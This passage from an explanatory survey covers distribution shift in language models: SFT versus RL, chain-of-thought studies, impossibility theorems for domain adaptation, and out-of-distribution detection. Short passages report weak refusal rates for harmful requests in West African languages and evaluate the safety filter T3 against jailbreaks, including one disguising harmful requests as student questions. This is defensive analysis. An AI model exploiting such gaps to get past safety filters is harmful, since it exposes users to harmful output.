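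As a remedy, Lin and colleagues named the four moves with random words in each training example. They also tried examples that included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows success rates for the Qwen model, with an average over three new sets of move names. The hardest puzzles had a larger grid and a second box.

| Training | Original puzzles | New move names | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
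| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 9 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100 | 58 | 28 |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 67 | 10 |

Varied prompts nearly solved the problem of new names but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning examples helped with both, though less with the names. Each kind of variety still mainly protected against its own kind of shift.

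The comparison favours SFT somewhat. Lin and colleagues chose the best version of each model partly by its scores on the shifted tests, which a developer could not do. The reasoning examples also came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same task.

The mathematics suggests why the data might matter more than the method. If an answer y to a question x earns a reward r of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the gradient of the expected reward is

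$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

In the basic form of reinforcement learning, wrong answers contribute nothing to the gradient, and each right answer contributes the same gradient as it would in SFT. The model therefore learns to imitate its own correct answers, which are newly sampled at every step. (Common versions also subtract the average reward, which makes wrong answers less likely.) A typical SFT dataset, by contrast, has only one answer per question, often from another model.

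Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this difference in data explains the gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on 12 other tasks, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse, but the gap nearly closed when SFT used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had, about 39,000. The gap disappeared when they also added about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number of answers used in reinforcement learning. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of its answers came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

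Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, which small datasets tend to miss. Reinforcement learning produced most of the data in their best mixture, so their result doesn't make it unnecessary. Some of the differences in scores may also reflect answer format. One SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model probably wasn't answering in the required format.

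### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning step by step could help with unfamiliar inputs, because a new problem may consist of familiar steps. Lin and colleagues' results on harder puzzles fit this idea. Chu and colleagues found that their models generalised better when they had more chances to check and revise an answer using feedback from a verification program.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that written reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the second moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. The models wrote out each intermediate step.

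The models got every step and answer right on combinations of operations they had seen in training. When training covered every pair of operations except moving a letter twice, they got 0.01% of problems using the missing pair fully right. Models trained on two operations in one order and tested on them in the other always gave the right final answer, but never the right steps. The order doesn't affect the answer, so they could get it right by repeating the procedure they had learned. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

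These failures are striking, but they come from extremely narrow training. Training a model on only a few combinations of two operations does little to teach it that they are separate parts it can recombine. The models quickly learned the missing combination when it made up as little as 0.015% of further training data. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which had much broader pretraining, but only after fine-tuning them on the same artificial task. The results are therefore better evidence about narrow training than about reasoning in general.

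Their theoretical argument has a similar limit. For a loss between 0 and B, they bound the test loss by the training loss plus 2BΔ and a term for sampling error, where Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions from 0 to 1. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the bound is at least B, the largest possible loss, so it allows a model to fail under a large shift but doesn't show that it will.

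Evidence from stronger models is mixed. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with extended reasoning on than off, and even at its highest reasoning setting it still did poorly in the rare programming languages unless it could also run code. Longer reasoning seems to help most when the model can check its steps.

### Where dedicated defences still matter

Anyone who can afford to run a strong general model on every input has less need for a separate defence against slang or a change of subject. For many classification tasks, switching to such a model would probably improve OOD accuracy more than any training method tested on BOSS. But small classifiers are still cheaper, and they did better than prompted models on in-distribution data. Small classifiers, and classifiers that their owners can't retrain, still face all the shifts they faced in 2020.

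Narrow fine-tuning can make even a large model fragile. Chu and colleagues' model had the ability to navigate under the new rules, but further training made it fail. A developer who fine-tunes a general model should therefore test it on changed instructions as well as new examples. Varying the prompts during training is an easy precaution.

A model may understand a harmful request in a language for which its safety training included few examples of refusal. In *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only about 35% to 55% in four West African languages. These figures are rough because there were only 14 requests per language. Reporting the refusal rate for the worst language, similar to worst-group accuracy, would expose such a gap.

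## Could one method work for every shift?

Each defence described so far helps with some shifts and fails on others. Better engineering may make these defences work for more shifts, but no method can work for all of them, because the available data sometimes fit more than one right answer.

### The same data with two right answers

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on film reviews that never use the word "sick", then deploys it on a forum where one review in ten is just "The film was sick." People on the forum might use the word to mean either bad or good. The labelled training reviews and the unlabelled forum reviews would be identical in both cases.

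A method can use only the data it receives, so it produces the same classifier in both worlds, and whatever label that classifier gives a "sick" review is wrong in one of them. If s is the share of such reviews, the error rates in worlds A and B satisfy

$$\mathrm{err}_A(f)+\mathrm{err}_B(f)\;\ge\; s.$$

With s = 0.1, the classifier gets at least 5% of the reviews wrong in one of the two worlds. This is true of any method, including rewriting, adaptation and robust training.

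A method can tell the two worlds apart only by using information that differs between them. One correctly labelled "sick" review would be enough. Longer reviews would help too, since someone who writes "sick, watching it again tomorrow" probably liked the film. A large language model may already have learned the forum's slang in pretraining, but in that case its training text differs between the two worlds. The problem remains for such a model only where its training text doesn't show what a word means, as with slang newer than the text.

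### What domain adaptation requires

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved more general results of this kind. They considered a learner with labelled data from the training distribution P and unlabelled data from the test distribution Q, and examined three assumptions:

- **Similar inputs:** the unlabelled texts from P and Q have similar distributions.
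- **A shared solution:** at least one of the classifiers that the learner can choose from has a low error on both.
- **Covariate shift:** the rule that links a text to its answer is the same in P and Q.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct label for each input doesn't, isn't enough to guarantee successful adaptation. The training and test inputs must also have similar distributions, and some classifier available to the learner must have low error on both.

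In the "sick" example, only similarity is missing. The word has one meaning in each world, so the rule doesn't change, and a classifier that knew the word's meaning in that world would do well on both sets of reviews. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that when similarity is missing, the learner's error can exceed one half with a probability of more than one half.

There may also be no single rule that works for both kinds of text. For example, suppose a set of classifiers judges reviews only by whether they contain the word "long". Film reviewers use it to complain about running time, and phone reviewers use it to praise battery life. If the word is equally common in both sets of reviews, these classifiers can't tell the two sets apart, but any rule based on the word that works for films fails for phones.

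When both assumptions hold, they limit the error on Q. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest combined error, λ = err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*). For any two classifiers, compare how often they disagree on texts from P and on texts from Q, and let d be the largest such difference. Following the argument in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, any classifier h then satisfies

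$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_Q(h^*)+Q(h\neq h^*)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_Q(h^*)+P(h\neq h^*)+d\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_P(h)+d+\lambda.$$

The first step holds because h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The second replaces disagreement on Q with disagreement on P, which differs from it by at most d. The third holds because when two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. With a training-distribution error of 5%, d = 0.10 and λ = 0.04, the error on Q is at most 19%. A developer can estimate the training error and d from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. But λ also depends on the correct labels for Q, which unlabelled text doesn't provide.

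Ben David and colleagues also examined reweighting the training data to match the unlabelled test inputs. They found pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

Adaptation can also require a lot of data, even under assumptions strong enough to make it possible. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

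### Why no single constraint removes every shortcut

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved a narrower result about methods that try to remove shortcuts. Many of these methods train the model's features to satisfy an independence constraint. CORAL and DANN, for example, train the features to be independent of the environment a text came from. IRM trains them so that, once the features are known, the label is independent of the environment.

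Kaur and colleagues begin with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

$$Y \leftarrow X_c \rightarrow X \leftarrow A.$$

For film reviews, X is the text and Y is the label. X_c is the causal features, here the opinions the reviewer expresses, and A is an attribute such as genre. X_c and A both affect the text, but only X_c determines the label. The model should therefore rely on X_c, which it can't observe directly. One way to find X_c is to require the model's features to have the same independence properties as X_c.

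Those properties depend on how the attribute became associated with the label. The table lists the four possibilities that Kaur and colleagues consider.

| Link between attribute and label | Example | Is X_c independent of A overall? | Is it independent among texts with the same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A site's page layout | Yes | Yes |
| Causal: the label affects the attribute | Crowd workers add "not" when asked for a contradiction | No | Yes |
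| Confounded: something else affects both | Heated threads affect both a comment's label and the groups it mentions | Yes | No |
| Selected: both affect which texts enter the data | An archive keeps horror reviews only if they are negative | No | Yes |

The causal case rules out overall independence. Suppose 60% of contradictions contain a negation word, compared with 10% of other sentence pairs. A feature that identified contradictions perfectly would then be associated with negation, so forcing it to be independent of negation across all pairs would make it worse at identifying contradictions. Among contradictions alone, the feature has no further association with negation, so it is safe to require independence within each label.

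The confounded case is the opposite. Suppose half of all comments are hostile and, independently, half are in heated threads. Moderators label a comment toxic if either is true. Every comment in a heated thread mentions a particular group, and no other comments do. Across all comments, hostility is independent of mentioning the group. But among toxic comments, all of the non-hostile ones come from heated threads and so mention the group, compared with half of the hostile ones. A correct measure of hostility would therefore break a rule that required it to be independent of group mentions within each label.

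Kaur and colleagues prove that no independence constraint is valid for all types of link. They list the constraints that X_c satisfies under each type, and no constraint appears on every list. Independence from the environment comes closest, failing only under selection if the causal features have the same distribution in every environment. If that distribution differs, for example because one site reviews better films than another, this constraint fails for every type.

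They also prove that a classifier must satisfy every constraint X_c satisfies to keep the same loss when the link between attribute and label changes. For any fixed constraint, there is a type of link under which X_c violates it. On data of that type, the constraint pushes the model away from the features it should use. This is true even if the data have only one misleading attribute.

A small experiment with artificial data agrees with the theorem. The label depended on which of four or five bands a number fell into, and the attribute had a simpler relation to the label that a network could easily learn instead. Kaur and colleagues built causal, confounded and selected versions of the data and trained networks with one of two constraints, independence overall or independence within each label. Independence within each label gave better test accuracy on the causal and selected data, while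 overall independence did better on the confounded data.

Training with the wrong constraint can give higher or lower accuracy than training with none. On photographs of toys in which the lighting predicted the type of toy, the right constraint gave an accuracy of 85.4%. Three wrong ones gave between 72.7% and 79.7%, compared with 65.5% from ordinary training. But strengthening the penalty for one of the wrong constraints reduced accuracy to below 40%.

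The theorem doesn't rule out methods that choose the constraint to suit the data. Kaur and colleagues propose one called CACM, in which the developer specifies how each attribute is related to the label and the algorithm derives the constraints. A statistical test can show whether an attribute and a label are linked, but the data generally can't reveal the type of link, so the developer has to know how the data arose. This is often realistic. For example, a developer who paid crowd workers to write contradictions can guess where the negation words came from. But CACM can't remove the influence of an attribute that nobody recorded.

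The theorem also doesn't apply to rewriting, larger pretraining sets or other methods that impose no independence constraint, though the two-world argument does.

### What each approach assumes

Each family of defences replaces the missing labels with an assumption. The table gives a change in film reviews that would violate each one.

| Approach | What it assumes | A shift that violates it |
|---|---|---|
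| Rewriting | Only the style has changed | Horror reviews become mostly positive, and every rewrite still mentions horror |
| Adaptation during use | Fitting the test inputs also improves the answers | "Sick" changes from a complaint to praise |
| Robust features | The shortcut varies across known groups | Horror reviews are equally negative on every training site but positive on the new one |
| DRO | The test distribution lies in the uncertainty set | The new reviews are about books, and no training group contains any |

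TLM, the adaptation method that minimises the perplexity of questions, relies on the assumption about gradients that Hu and colleagues checked on batches of examples.

Since these assumptions fail under different shifts, combining defences could cover more shifts. Suppose the new reviews are full of slang and mostly about documentaries. A rewriter could put them into standard English, and a classifier trained with DRO could handle the larger share of documentaries. Neither defence would be enough alone, and the combination works only if the rewriter preserves the meaning and the rewritten reviews resemble a group in the training data. It also doesn't help with a review like "The film was sick", where "sick" could be praise or criticism.

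There is some evidence that combining methods works. In question-answering tests by Ye and colleagues, robust training followed by adaptation did better than either alone. CACM combines constraints by adding a separate penalty for each attribute, and Kaur and colleagues tested it on images in which two attributes changed at once.

| Images and what changed | Ordinary training | Best existing method | CACM |
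|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour and rotation | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys: lighting and camera angle | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Birds: background and weather (worst group) | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

CACM was the most accurate each time, but 54.1% on the digits is barely better than guessing between two classes. When the researchers specified the wrong type of link for each attribute in the toy photographs, CACM's accuracy fell to 65.1%, close to that of ordinary training. They also chose the settings using validation data from the test distribution, which a developer wouldn't have.

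Li and colleagues note that a defence against one kind of shift sometimes makes a model worse on another. For instance, removing training examples that a simple classifier can get right from superficial patterns may reduce the model's use of shortcuts. But it can also lower accuracy on new domains and robustness to attack, because the removed examples contain useful information about language too. Pretraining and data augmentation that teach general knowledge of language seem less prone to this problem, since they can help with both new domains and attacks.

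### Possible shifts and likely ones

One reply to the impossibility results is that they cover every conceivable shift, while real language changes in far fewer ways. No community swaps the meanings of "good" and "bad" while keeping everything else the same. When a word gains a new sense, the surrounding text usually gives clues to it.

This is a strong reply. The error guaranteed by the two-world argument is proportional to the share of ambiguous texts. If only one review in a thousand depends on a word whose meaning the data don't settle, the guaranteed error rate is just 0.05% in one of the worlds. The results for large prompted models also show that one system can handle tweets, contracts and film reviews without a separate defence for each. A method that works for most of the shifts people encounter may well be possible.

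But that claim is weaker than saying one method works for every shift, and only tests on real shifts can support it. The range of real shifts also changes over time, as new slang appears and models take on new tasks. Attackers make the problem harder, because they look for the rare inputs that a defence doesn't cover.

### Declining to answer

A classifier could avoid being wrong in either world by leaving the "sick" reviews unlabeled. It would then label only 90% of the reviews, but that may be the better choice when mistakes have serious consequences.

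Theorists have formalized this idea as testable learning with distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and must either produce a classifier with low error or reject the test sample. The learner therefore tests whether the shift is harmless instead of assuming that it is.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply a similar idea to harmful prompts. Most safety filters learn to recognise known threats, so a new kind of attack may get past them. Their method, T3, learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags anything that looks unusual compared with those prompts.

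T3 uses three existing models to turn each prompt into vectors. Around each of the m safe prompts, it draws a ball that reaches to that prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour, so the balls are small where safe prompts are close together. It then calculates four numbers for a new prompt:

- **Precision:** whether the prompt falls inside any of the balls.
- **Density:** the number of balls that contain it, divided by km.
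- **Recall:** the share of safe prompts inside a ball around the new prompt, which reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test.
- **Coverage:** whether that ball contains any safe prompt at all.

Using three models gives 12 numbers per prompt. T3 fits a statistical model to the numbers for safe prompts and flags any prompt whose numbers don't match it. Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts under test, so the same prompt can get a different score in a different batch.

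The next table shows the false alarm rate, the percentage of safe prompts that each method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The ranges cover two versions of T3 that use different statistical models.

| Test set | T3 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of human resources policies | 0.4–0.6 | 74.2 |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0–2.5 | 51.7 |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 15.8–17.3 | 66.5 |
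| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2–20.8 | 14.1 |
| OR-Bench (harmless prompts that sound risky) | 22.2–25.2 | 14.8 |
| XSTest (prompts near the line between safe and unsafe) | 81.4–87.6 | 73.8 |

T3 did far better than the other methods on the first three sets and somewhat worse on the rest. The paper's summary overstates some of T3's advantages. For one hate-speech set, it compares T3's 3.5% with 61.7% for the "best baseline", but the paper also reports 10.7% for Perspective, a commercial tool for scoring toxicity.

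The safe prompts in most of these tests also came from the same general collections as T3's training data. T3 could therefore have caught many of the human resources violations because their subject was unfamiliar, whether or not it detected the harm. It performed almost equally well on harmful prompts in more than 14 languages, but it had learned from safe English text, so it may also have flagged some prompts for being in another language. These tests provide little evidence of how often T3 flags harmless prompts in unfamiliar dialects or on unfamiliar subjects, which is the important question for a service with varied users.

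T3 also needs safe and harmful text to be different enough. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on pairs of chatbot answers, treating the answer people preferred in each pair as safe. The preferred and rejected answers were very similar, and both sets contained toxic text. Neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance. T3 did much better on a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student, with a false alarm rate of 4.4%.

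### Can a system learn to recognise unfamiliar text?

Refusing unfamiliar inputs avoids the impossibility results only if a system can recognise those inputs, and its ability to do so is also limited. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution data from in-distribution examples alone. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves that no algorithm can do so in general if the two kinds of data may overlap. For example, if the same sentence can be either a familiar request or a new one, a detector has to treat both alike.

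Fang and colleagues proved that, even without the overlap, basic neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Limiting the length of texts makes their number finite, but it is still too large for this to help much in practice. The researchers conclude that different situations need different detectors and that nobody should expect a universal one.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the negative result to detectors of any form. Even without overlap, infinitely many familiar distributions can fit the same finite sample, and they differ in which new inputs count as unfamiliar.

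Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results depend on extra assumptions, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. If the two are always more than a distance τ apart, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example without ever accepting an unfamiliar input. It rejects fewer familiar inputs as the number of training examples grows. The developer may not know in advance how many examples are enough, unless the familiar data lie in a region of limited size. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have properties like these.

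A detector that compares only inputs can't detect a change in the right answer for the same input. Suppose "sick" was a complaint in the training reviews but is praise on the new forum. The detector would still accept "The film was sick" because the sentence is familiar from training.
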